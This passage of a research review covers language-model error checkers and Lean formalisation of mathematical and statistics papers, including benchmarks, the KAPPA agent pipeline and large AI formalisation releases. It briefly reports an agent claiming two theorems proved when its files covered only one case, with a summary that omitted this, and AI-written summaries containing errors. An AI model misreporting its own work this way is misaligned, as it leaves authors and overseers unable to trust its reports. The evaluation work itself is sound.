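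Two of the systems in the same test, 'coarse and Reviewer3, scored only 21% and 27%. Both return a short list of the most important points, typically five to ten per paper, while OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made about 19 comments per paper in another part of the study. Systems that comment more have an advantage in recall tests, even if a busy author would prefer the short list. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure precision with experts, but votes on their public website give some idea of it. Users voted on only 690 of 27,587 comments (2.5%), so the voters may not be typical. They rejected 283 comments. A language model sorted these by likely reason for rejection, attributing 39% to false alarms, 17% to trivial points and 22% to correct criticism that the author had dismissed.

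Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a flipped sign in a minor term, to blatant, such as a formula whose dimensions make no sense. To measure false alarms directly, they also gave the twelve review systems a clean copy of each paper.

On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best, finding 81% of all planted errors and 91% of the mathematical ones. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found the most errors overall, 71%, and GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on the mathematical ones with 76%. Results varied widely by model. With a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 64% of the errors in the machine learning papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11%.

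The instructions mattered almost as much for some models. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 44% with the one-sentence request to 72% with the detailed instructions, which run to 978 lines. Claude Code, an agent that uses the same model and can run programs, wrote no scripts when given the one-sentence request and 21 when given the detailed instructions. With the detailed instructions, it found 71% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers, compared with 55% for the model without tools. An author who types "please review this paper" into a chat window may therefore get a much worse check than the published scores suggest.

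All the systems had the most trouble with citation errors. The planted ones included slightly altered values from a cited paper, methods credited to the wrong paper and reversed conclusions. Skepthical, which always retrieves the cited paper, found 47% of these in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers but never did, according to its logs. Retrieval gave no advantage in machine learning, where Skepthical found 53% and three systems that didn't retrieve the papers found 58–60%. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute this partly to the machine learning errors being easier to spot, since general knowledge of the field was enough to catch 14 of the 45, compared with 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seem to know the machine learning literature better. That familiarity may not extend to safety research, where papers often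 cite very recent posts and reports.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the reports on clean papers were clearly false, but the rate was higher for mathematical reports. Across the stronger systems, the checking step rejected 30% of mathematical reports on astrophysics papers and 67% of those on machine learning papers, compared with 3% of general comments. Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the mathematical reports, so errors in that module could have raised or lowered their rejection rates.

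These numbers aren't directly comparable to the GPT-5 checker's much better 83% precision, because precision depends on how many errors a text contains. A checker that raises two false alarms on every paper has 80% precision if it also finds eight real errors, but 33% if there is only one to find. Zubeldia and colleagues counted false alarms on papers without planted errors, whereas Bianchi and colleagues chose papers in which their checker had already reported something serious. With the same checker, a careful author should expect a larger share of false alarms than a careless one.

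### Errors that authors later corrected

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team, a developer of open language models, includes MathErrataBench, a benchmark of 717 issues in 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis. The team started mainly from changes that authors had made in later versions of their preprints, and excluded typos and matters of style. Only 47 issues counted as serious, meaning that no known repair exists, or that a full repair needs an essentially new proof or gives up a major part of the result.

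Eleven models each read the full source of every paper once. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of all issues and 45 of the 47 serious ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each found between 52% and 54% of all issues and about four in five of the serious ones. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, found 51.5% of all issues and 42 of the serious ones.

The average recall of the eleven models varied by kind of issue:

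| Kind of issue | Number | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem that claims more than its proof shows | 93 | 55% |
| Broken proof step | 210 | 53% |
| Missing or violated premise | 173 | 44% |
| Faulty algorithm | 75 | 36% |
| Overclaim in the text | 131 | 35% |
| Other false assertion | 35 | 32% |

A broken proof step is visible where it occurs. In one example, a lemma stated a strong form of convergence, but the results cited in its proof give only a weaker form. To detect a missing premise, a checker must notice something the text doesn't mention, such as whether an operator can take the input the proof gives it. Finding an overclaim in the text requires comparing a sentence with a theorem that may be many pages away. One paper claimed faster-than-linear convergence in its text, but its analysis had proved only a linear rate. Such overclaims are an important weakness in safety research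 because many readers rely on the introduction and never look at the theorem.

However, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, had largely closed this gap. It found 79% of the issues in formal results, 77% of those in algorithms and 74% of the overclaims in the text. GPT-5.6 Sol found 60% of the issues in formal results but only 37% of the overclaims.

GPT-6 Astra's high score partly reflects how much it reported. It made about 15 reports per paper, while the other models made between 2 and 7, and the benchmark doesn't penalise extra reports. Over 200 papers, it made about 3,000 reports and found 555 of the listed issues. If each of these took one report, more than four in five of its reports matched nothing on the list. The unmatched reports may include both false alarms and real errors that the authors never corrected, and the benchmark can't distinguish between them.

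The number of reports is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The six downloadable models together found 526 issues, fewer than GPT-6 Astra alone, although they must have made at least 12 reports per paper in total. Many of those reports presumably repeated one another. GLM-5.3 also found 89% of the serious issues with no more than 7 reports per paper, so a model can find most of the serious issues without producing a very long list.

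A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored whether each report matched a listed issue. OpenAI made Luna and two of the models it scored, and the K2 Team did not test whether its scoring favours them. Language models can work well as judges on a narrow task. In the FLAWS study, Xi and colleagues found that their automatic scoring agreed with human decisions in 246 of 253 cases, but the task was only to check whether a model had pointed at the right passage. It is harder to determine whether two explanations describe the same mathematical flaw.

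Even for serious issues, the test is too small to measure the success rate very precisely. With 45 successes out of 47, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. The test also covers mainly errors that authors eventually noticed, which may be easier to find than errors that remain uncorrected. The corrected versions are public, so some of the models may have seen them in training.

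Finding most of the errors is also much easier than finding every error in one paper. GPT-6 Astra found every listed issue in 92 of the 200 papers, but described them all correctly, with the right severity, in only 24. Of the 717 issues, 72 were missed by every model. Of those, 57 were minor and one, a claim in the text, was serious. Combining models helps, but only to a point, because errors that one model misses are often hard for the others too. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, combining six models raised recall from 72% to 83%.

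No study here establishes how much easier planted errors are to find than natural ones. GPT-5.5 found 81% of the planted errors in machine learning papers, while its successor GPT-5.6 Sol found 54% of the issues on the list of author corrections. This is consistent with planted errors being easier to find, but the papers came from different fields, and the later test included overclaims and missing premises that the earlier one mostly lacked. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that errors written by a language model may tend to be ones that other language models detect easily. Planted errors can also be very hard to find, as those in FLAWS are, at least after a filter has removed the ones that the model can find.

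### Mathematicians checking real papers

Mathematicians have started using language models to look for unknown errors in papers. The K2 Team mentions one such search by Dekoninck and colleagues at MathArena, a project that tests language models on mathematics. Dekoninck's group looked for errors in the main results of arXiv preprints and graded each error as an edge case, minor or major.

In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports results from a search for counterexamples in 656 preprints from before August 2026 and 137 from August and September. The results use grades with the same names. An edge case is a statement whose intent is clear but which fails if taken literally. A minor error has a simple repair, and a major error means a central claim needs reworking.

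| Result of the search | Before August 2026 | August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The percentages correspond to 39 papers with major errors in the older group and 2 in the newer one. Two is too few to say much about major errors, but the rise in papers with no counterexample is large. Many colleagues have told Gehrunger that they have an AI model check a draft before they put it online, and this has uncovered some serious errors. That could explain the change, although the two groups of papers may also differ in subject or length. If it does, the number of errors has probably fallen by less than the table suggests, because the remaining errors are mainly ones that such models miss.

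*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a smaller experiment. Castillo-Ramirez, a professor at the University of Guadalajara, used AI over several months to check a few dozen published papers in familiar research areas. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. For some, the AI found counterexamples to published theorems.

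One of the five papers was Castillo-Ramirez's own, from 2023. According to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol's report, the proof of one theorem wrongly described the kernels of certain functions (which inputs the functions send to the same output), but the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description. A co-author had found the same problem a few months earlier, so the error was real, and the model had found it without a hint.

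All five reports were correct, which is encouraging, but a checker that is right only 55% of the time would get five out of five about once in twenty attempts. Castillo-Ramirez's AI also reported errors in fewer papers, perhaps 10–20%, than the search Gehrunger describes, which found a minor or major error in 36% of the older preprints. Refereed papers may contain fewer errors, or a dedicated search for counterexamples may find more than a general request.

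Castillo-Ramirez thinks the main advantage is that reported errors are easy to confirm. If the AI claims that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can verify that in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks. A vague report that a step "needs more justification" can't be confirmed as quickly, so it makes sense to ask the model for a specific counterexample wherever one could exist. Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, and warns that a search that finds nothing is far from equivalent to a Lean certificate.

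## Can a proof assistant check the paper's own proof?

A language model's objection to a proof is an informal argument that somebody still has to check. A Lean certificate avoids this problem because anyone can run Lean on the same file and get the same answer. But the certificate only shows that the theorem is true, and a theorem can be true even if the paper's proof of it is wrong. To check the paper's proof, someone has to translate it into Lean step by step.

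### How Lean works

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem squares (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The part before `:=` is the formal statement that, for any real numbers a and b, 2ab is at most a² + b². The rest is the proof. `sq_nonneg` is an existing theorem that squares are never negative, applied here to a − b. `nlinarith` is a procedure that searches for a way to derive the goal from such facts. Here it only has to expand (a − b)² ≥ 0 to a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0 and rearrange.

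The search procedure writes its full proof as a chain of elementary steps and passes it to the kernel, Lean's small core program. If a bug in the search procedure produces an invalid step, the kernel should reject it.

`sq_nonneg` comes from Mathlib, a free library of definitions and proved theorems that Lean users maintain. If Mathlib defines a concept, a translator can use that definition. Otherwise the translator has to write one, and may get it wrong.

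A Lean file can also compile without a full proof. A user can write `sorry` in place of a proof, which is useful in drafts. Lean then gives a warning but treats the theorem as proved. Users can also add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and a user might add another for a cited theorem that Mathlib lacks. This is risky because if an added axiom contradicts something Lean can already prove, every statement becomes provable, including 0 = 1. A short command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of `sorry`.

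### Some proof or the author's proof

Suppose a paper has a lemma that for positive numbers a and b, ab/(a + b) is at most the smaller of the two. The lemma is true, because ab/(a + b) is a multiplied by b/(a + b), which is less than 1, and the same argument works for b. But suppose the author argues that the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), is at most the smaller number, so ab/(a + b) is at most half the smaller number. Both claims are false. For 1 and 4, the harmonic mean is 8/5, which is more than 1, and ab/(a + b) is 4/5, which is more than 1/2. A model asked to prove the lemma in Lean would probably use the easy correct argument. Lean would accept it, and the invalid proof would stay in the paper.

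This matters to a reader who uses the false bound with the factor of one half or borrows the method for another problem, but not to one who only needs the lemma. Failure is also more informative if the prover has to follow the printed proof, because the author learns which step it couldn't justify. If a model is free to look for any proof and finds none, the theorem may be false or merely hard to prove.

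Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that a Lean proof of a theorem does not show that the written proof is correct. Their examples include OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. So even if the formal statement is faithful and the theorem is therefore true, readers can't rely on the Lean check to confirm the written proof.

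Experts have long found errors in printed proofs by translating them by hand. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (Tan, 2026) describes translating the major results of a number theory paper into Lean without language models. Tan found many errors and omissions in the printed proof and dealt with all of them in the final Lean version. But a single statistics paper can take an expert weeks to translate.

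### Following a paper step by step

*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes software that automates this work. It directs a group of Claude agents to translate a paper's proofs into Lean and check them one result at a time. Some of Wang's funding comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

One agent first lists the paper's theorems, lemmas and other numbered results, and notes which depend on which. For each result, a drafting agent writes the formal statement and splits the printed proof into steps. Each step becomes a separate small theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof.

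Before anyone attempts a proof, a reviewing agent compares the draft with the paper. It checks the hypotheses, the constants, the range of each variable and the order of phrases such as "for every" and "there is". For example, one test paper states that there is a constant C such that the variance of a sample proportion is at most C/n for every sample size n. If a translator reverses the order, so that C can depend on n, the statement becomes trivial. Once the reviewer approves the draft, a program records a fingerprint of it, a short code used to detect later changes to the statement.

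A proving agent then replaces each `sorry` with a proof, which must follow the paper's argument. If the paper gives no valid reason for a step, the agent leaves a gap and moves on. An auditing agent recompiles the finished files, compares the fingerprints and runs fixed checks, such as that no `sorry` remains and that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

When one agent suspects a problem in the paper, another tries to build a counterexample in Lean. KAPPA records the problem only after a third agent has reviewed the second agent's ruling. No agent reviews its own work, but the writers and reviewers are all Claude models, so they may misread a sentence in the same way.

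Every numbered result gets one of four verdicts. "Verified unconditionally" means that the whole printed argument passed the check. "Verified conditionally" means that it passed assuming certain inputs, such as a cited lemma, which KAPPA writes into the theorem as explicit hypotheses. "Issue recorded" means that the result has a confirmed problem. "Unfinished" does not count against the paper.

KAPPA also sorts the issues by what the authors need to change:

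| Class of issue | Meaning | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The printed conclusion is false | x² ≥ x for every real x |
| Argument gap | The reason given for a step fails, but the conclusion may be true | The harmonic mean argument above |
| Assumption gap | A step needs a hypothesis that the authors never state | A lemma that fails for a variable that is always zero |
| Exposition gap | The conclusion is true, but the text leaves out a case | None as a final verdict |
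| Domain clarification | The text is ambiguous, and the conclusion depends on the reading | "The unit interval", with or without its endpoints |

Two further classes cover faults in the Lean translation, which the authors of the paper don't have to fix.

The x² ≥ x example comes from a two-lemma demonstration. The printed proof relies on the claim that the factors x and x − 1 always have the same sign, which would make their product, x² − x, at least zero. The prover could not justify this and stopped. The issue-checking agent then wrote the printed claim as a formal statement and refuted it with x = 1/2, and Lean accepted the refutation. For that value, the factors are 1/2 and −1/2, and x² is 1/4, less than 1/2. Another agent confirmed that the formal statement was no stronger than the printed lemma and that x = 1/2 met all the paper's conditions.

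At the end of a run, a language model writes a summary for the authors. These summaries were much less reliable than the Lean files. A fact-checking agent found between 9 and 25 problems in each of 14 first drafts, including wrong line numbers and, in the demonstration, a suggested correction that no reviewer had proposed. Authors should therefore look at the Lean evidence before acting on the summary.

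### Seven test papers

She and Wang wrote four short papers with deliberate flaws and listed the correct verdicts before running KAPPA. They also gave KAPPA the uncorrected versions of three published statistics papers that their authors later corrected. The agents had no network access, and a scan of their logs found no sign that they had seen the answers.

| Paper | Results checked | Outcome | Time | Cost |
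|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample variance | 6 | 5 verdicts acceptable | 82 min | $14.54 |
| Sample proportions | 6 | 5 verdicts acceptable | 75 min | $14.74 |
| Linear shrinkage | 4 | 4 verdicts acceptable | 71 min | $9.85 |
| Empirical distributions | 3 | 3 verdicts acceptable | 81 min | $14.32 |
| Comparing forecasts (published) | 5 | Known error found, and 2 others | 130 min | $36.36 |
| Heavy-tailed distributions (published) | 12 | Known error found, and 7 others | 171 min | $65.24 |
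| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (published) | 6 | Both known errors found | 154 min | $36.37 |

In one of the two disagreements, KAPPA was arguably right. The sample variance paper contains a false lemma, which states that the variance s² is at most the average of the squared observations. For the observations 1 and −1, the variance is 2 and the average of the squares is 1. A corollary correctly states that s² is at most 2 if all observations lie between −1 and 1. The answer key treated the corollary's proof as sound apart from its use of the lemma. But the proof also uses the claim that s² is at most 1, which is false for the same two observations, so no correction to the lemma could fix the proof. She and Wang checked this by hand and agreed. In a trial run with an earlier version, however, KAPPA had given the same verdict as the key, so its classification of borderline steps can change between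 runs.

The other disagreement was about a fact that the paper calls "well known" and doesn't prove. According to the key, KAPPA should have listed it as a condition. KAPPA instead proved it from Mathlib and reported the result as unconditional. The mathematics was right, but the summary table didn't show that the paper assumes the fact.

The published papers are a harder test. The paper on comparing forecasts uses e-values, scores that measure the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, an e-value must be at most 1 on average. The paper had stated that this holds even if the analyst uses the data to decide when to stop. KAPPA refuted the claim with a fair coin and forecasts made two steps ahead. The analyst stops at time 3 if the coin shows one side and at time 4 if it shows the other. The e-value is then either 3/2 or 1, with an average of 5/4. KAPPA also suggested the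 repair that the authors had published.

In the heavy-tailed distributions paper, the main theorem is true, but its proof drops a nonpositive term from a sum. This can only make the sum larger, so the result is an upper bound where the proof needs a lower one. KAPPA found this step and suggested a shorter repair than the authors' own. It also found seven problems that the correction doesn't mention, including two theorems that are false as stated. Most were missing conditions for extreme cases, and none affects the main theorem. She and Wang confirmed all seven, and five of them are still in the journal version.

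The paper on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples, describes one corollary as "a direct consequence" of a theorem. KAPPA found that one of the theorem's conditions fails when a parameter β lies between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.585). The authors' correction gives the same range.

These are impressive results, but three papers are too few to give a reliable rate, as She and Wang acknowledge. The models may also have seen two of the corrections in training. Memory can't explain the result for the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo paper, because its correction appeared after the models' training data ended. But for that paper She and Wang restricted the check to results around the known error, which gave KAPPA more help in knowing where to look than it had with the other two.

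She and Wang chose the published papers partly because Mathlib can mostly express their proofs, so the tests also measure how KAPPA does on proofs of that kind. In the paper on empirical distributions, one theorem needed a random process called the Brownian bridge, which their version of Mathlib lacked. KAPPA defined the process by its properties and proved the theorem for any process with those properties. A person still has to confirm that such a process exists, because the theorem would be trivially true if none did.

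### The same model without KAPPA

She and Wang also gave the three published papers directly to Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger of the two models that KAPPA uses. In one set-up, the model worked as an agent that could run Lean. In the other, it received the paper in a chat, without tools. Both found the published error in every paper. The table counts verdicts on the 23 results:

| | KAPPA | Agent with Lean | Chat without tools |
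|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Backed by a faithful Lean theorem without conditions | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Hidden assumption, narrower statement or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

KAPPA's advantage in correct verdicts is small, and all of it comes from the paper on heavy-tailed distributions. The comparison may also favour KAPPA, because the original answer key for that paper listed only the published error, and the other correct answers came from hand checks of problems that KAPPA reported. Language models did the grading under fixed rules, and She and Wang checked it.

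The clearer benefit is that readers can tell what each verdict depends on. In the forecasting paper, the agent with Lean reported two theorems as proved, but its files covered only one of two cases, and its summary didn't mention the restriction. She and Wang noticed this only by reading every file. But the agent sometimes proved facts that KAPPA had left as conditions.

KAPPA costs far more than an ordinary review by a language model. The GPT-5 checker of Bianchi and colleagues cost less than 50 cents a paper, while checking each published paper with KAPPA cost at least 70 times as much. An author could reasonably run the GPT-5 checker on every draft and save KAPPA for the theorems that matter most. Rechecking a corrected paper costs less, because KAPPA redoes only the results that the changes affect. For the published papers, rechecking took 54 to 88 minutes and cost $15 to $31.

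Authors can also help agents with their hardest task, deciding what an ambiguous sentence means. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a similar tool that stops and asks the author whenever a statement has more than one reading. The author also decides on every repair that could change what the paper claims. This makes the translation more trustworthy, but an outside reader needs the author's cooperation to use the tool this way.

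### Thousands of papers at once

In December 2026, Google DeepMind released a collection of mathematics and computer science papers that its Gemini 4 model had translated into Lean. Published counts differ. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites an outside count of 27,939 papers on 5 December, while miho's *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku* gives 25,031. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) has 28,000 in the headline but 280 million in the text, because of a stray character meaning "ten thousand".

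The "Refuted Key Results" label attracted the most attention. When Gemini could not prove a statement as it had translated it, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and had Lean check that. Noles reports in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* that 1,109 papers carry the label, or 4.0% of the larger count. The share is 2.1% in mathematics and 5.9% in computer science.

In one paper on Bayesian learning, parts of the argument assume that a loss function reaches its minimum. Gemini's counterexample is a curve that approaches zero without reaching it, as e⁻ˣ does when x grows. The gap affects several theorems, but Gemini added the missing condition and proved the corrected versions. The finding is useful if the paper really omits the condition. But if the paper had restricted the parameters to a closed and bounded set on an earlier page, the counterexample would refute only Gemini's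 translation, because a continuous function always reaches its minimum on such a set.

The same is true of every refutation in the collection. Lean confirms that the formal statement is false, but this refutes the printed theorem only if the two statements mean the same thing. Google DeepMind warns that a mismatch may come from an unstated assumption, a convention in the field or a mistake in translation. miho adds that Gemini may have used an outdated version of a paper. According to 新智元, the records were marked "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted" at the time of release, so an AI had reviewed the translations and nobody had yet contacted the authors.

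Some of the objections look serious. miho describes a claim in a 2025 *Journal of Modern Dynamics* paper that certain averages approach 1. In Gemini's counterexample, their real part stays at one half. The disputed claim is also in the published version. Gemini proposed a repair for that problem but found others in the paper that it could not fix. A 2026 conference paper adds a rule to a proof system to make it more powerful, and Gemini's objection is that the rule already follows from the old ones. Specialists still have to judge both objections.

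The 4% could therefore be higher or lower than the true error rate for published papers. It includes mistranslations, but it misses flawed proofs of true theorems and any false theorems for which Gemini failed to find a counterexample. The gap between computer science and mathematics is also hard to interpret. Computer scientists may make more mistakes, or they may leave more assumptions unstated, which would make their papers harder to translate.

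KAPPA could be used to sort the 1,109 labelled papers, since it requires a second agent to confirm each problem. At the per-paper prices of the three published tests, this would cost roughly $40,000 to $72,000, though Mathlib may not cover many of the papers.

Google DeepMind's project website, *Formal Papers*, states that the kernel has checked the translations and that they contain no `sorry`. It also says that people still need to verify whether each formal statement matches the paper, whether the cited "megatheorems" are correctly formulated, and whether the remarks on each paper are right.

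Megatheorems are known results that the project adds as axioms because no Lean proof of them is available. The project records which papers depend on them, but a badly worded megatheorem could make false theorems provable. KAPPA's approach is safer because it writes a cited result into the theorem as a hypothesis, so the theorem reads "if this lemma holds, then ...". If the lemma is false as written, the theorem becomes useless, but it doesn't make false theorems provable.

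Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, argues that people must repeat such checks, because a later update to a library may change what a definition means while every file still compiles. Guu describes unchecked definitions as a debt that grows as others build on them. A collection of this size could build up such a debt quickly.

Better models will probably make fewer translation errors, but they may never remove the need for judgement. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show that ambiguities in ordinary papers are common or hard to resolve.

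### Which safety claims can Lean check?

Lean can check claims that follow by logic from stated assumptions. In AI safety, these are mainly theorems, bounds and probability arguments. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), Geoffrey Irving announced a Lean version of a theorem about debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Irving called the theorem fairly simple and said the basic definitions were now available for follow-up results. The natural latents theorem mentioned earlier is another example.

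Probability arguments are good candidates for this kind of check because their conclusions often depend heavily on a hidden assumption. In the earlier hypothetical, a monitoring system misses each of two attacks at most 10% of the time, and the authors conclude that it misses both at most 1% of the time. A prover that follows their argument has to multiply 0.1 by 0.1, which it can't justify without a hypothesis that the misses are independent. The conclusion fails, for example, if the system misses both attacks in one of ten equally likely situations and neither in the other nine, because it then misses each attack 10% of the time and both attacks 10% of the time. Under KAPPA's rules this would be an error, since the printed conclusion is false.

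Lean can't check the 10% figure, because it is a measurement that depends on how the researchers chose the attacks and counted the misses. A Lean proof can only include it as a hypothesis. The proof can still help a reader by listing everything its conclusion depends on, including the two measured rates and the independence of the misses. The reader could then look for evidence for each.

Lean could confirm the 45-month sum in the *AI 2027* forecast, but not the guess behind it. A calculator is enough for that sum, so a proof assistant is worth the effort mainly when the deduction is long or subtle.

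Many safety claims also use words such as "deceptive" or "aligned", which have no agreed mathematical definition. To prove that a training method never produces a deceptive model, researchers must first define deception precisely. Lean can check the proof under whatever definition they choose, but people have to decide whether that definition covers the behaviour they are worried about.

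## What can still be wrong when a proof has been checked in Lean?

People use the phrase "checked in Lean" for several different achievements, some of them much weaker than it suggests. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, sets out four questions to ask before relying on the phrase, particularly if an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
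2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Computers can do most of the compiling and proof testing, but comparing the formal statement with the paper takes judgement, and most known failures occur in that comparison.

### A statement that looks right

The Xena Project's example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which in Lean looks roughly like this:

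```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

The statement appears to express the theorem that no natural numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile. Requiring x and y to be positive would fix it.

This mistake would surface when somebody tried to prove the statement, because no proof exists. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) mentions a real case, problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version that was weaker than the question Erdős meant to ask, and nobody noticed the difference until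 the proof turned out to be trivial.

Lean's arithmetic is another source of such mistakes. Its functions must return a value for every input, so by convention 2/0 is 0, √−1 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0. *ProofVMM* (2026), which describes a method for auditing Lean proofs, lists these default values among the causes of error its audit found. Suppose a safety paper defines a monitor's miss rate as missed attacks divided by attempted attacks. If there are no attempts, the rate is 0/0, which Lean evaluates to 0. One could then prove in Lean that some set of attacks gives a miss rate below 1% simply by choosing the empty set.

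An expert can spot the zero in Fermat's Last Theorem by reading one line, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the groups from which all finite groups are built. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, including about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The Xena Project's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the ones that fit into no general family, and thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom proved it. The proof is good evidence against some errors, such as a definition that describes the wrong group, because the list would then probably omit a real group and the theorem would be false. But if a definition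 accidentally covered too many groups, the theorem would still be true, only weaker.

### The Lean code in OpenAI's release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that Lean proofs would accompany the release, and about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The Xena Project counts 290 theorems with code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem in any form. OpenAI never said that it did, and may have released the papers before some of the Lean translations were finished.

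Paper 194, for instance, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though the Xena Project considers the corollary impressive in itself. A large amount of Lean code doesn't guarantee that the headline theorem has been checked, either. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which goes through the release result by result, reports that one group of papers has hundreds of Lean files that cover only companion results.

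A newer case is OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the sphere's standard smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but readers have to rely on the papers for that claim.

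Even when a paper's main theorem has a complete Lean proof, the paper may contain lemmas that Lean hasn't checked. Bastounis and colleagues compared Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the closest theorem in the Lean code. Both bound the first m derivatives of a function by the derivatives of another function. The paper's bound uses derivatives up to order m + 4, while the Lean version uses them up to order m + 5, so the Lean result is weaker. The Lean proof of the main theorem doesn't need the stronger bound, but a mathematician who uses the lemma as printed can't rely on Lean having checked it.

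OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, and the Xena Project attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. This is weak evidence that Lean protected the other papers. If the three papers shared one mistake, chance alone would place it among the papers without Lean code more than half the time, because those papers make up 55% of the release.

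Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, according to the Xena Project, people had still not tested this systematically, although its author saw no reason to expect failures.

### How often are formal statements wrong?

The most careful evidence comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers in the *Annals*, a top mathematics journal, into Lean by hand, without the proofs. They reviewed every statement in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for remaining errors, and checked what the models reported.

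| Result of the AI audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| No significant issue | 32 |
| Assumption missing from the published theorem | 7 |
| Mistake in the Lean translation | 11 |

After expert review, 22% of the 50 translations were still wrong. Because the sample is small, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 13% to 35%. It may be higher for difficult statements, because the team mostly chose easy ones. Mathlib already had all the definitions needed for 36 of the 50.

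The team corrected the mistakes before releasing the statements and has heard of no others since. By 2 October, other people and companies had submitted accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50. Those proofs show that the 40 formal statements are true, but some could still be weaker than the published theorems.

The seven gaps in the papers themselves were nearly all trivial. One theorem states that a probability is at most a constant times the logarithm of a whole number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, this bound is 0 but the probability is positive, so the theorem fails. The authors obviously meant ℓ to be larger. A program that searches for counterexamples would still refute the theorem as printed, so some of the papers that Google DeepMind labelled "Refuted" may have faults no more serious than this.

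FormalConjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, contained 3,604 statements in early October and had received 511 fixes for misformalisations. That is about 14 fixes per 100 statements, but the error rate could be higher or lower, because one statement may have needed several fixes, one fix may have covered several statements, and the count excludes errors that nobody has found. Such errors could survive for a long time, because people will usually blame a failed proof attempt on the difficulty of the problem.

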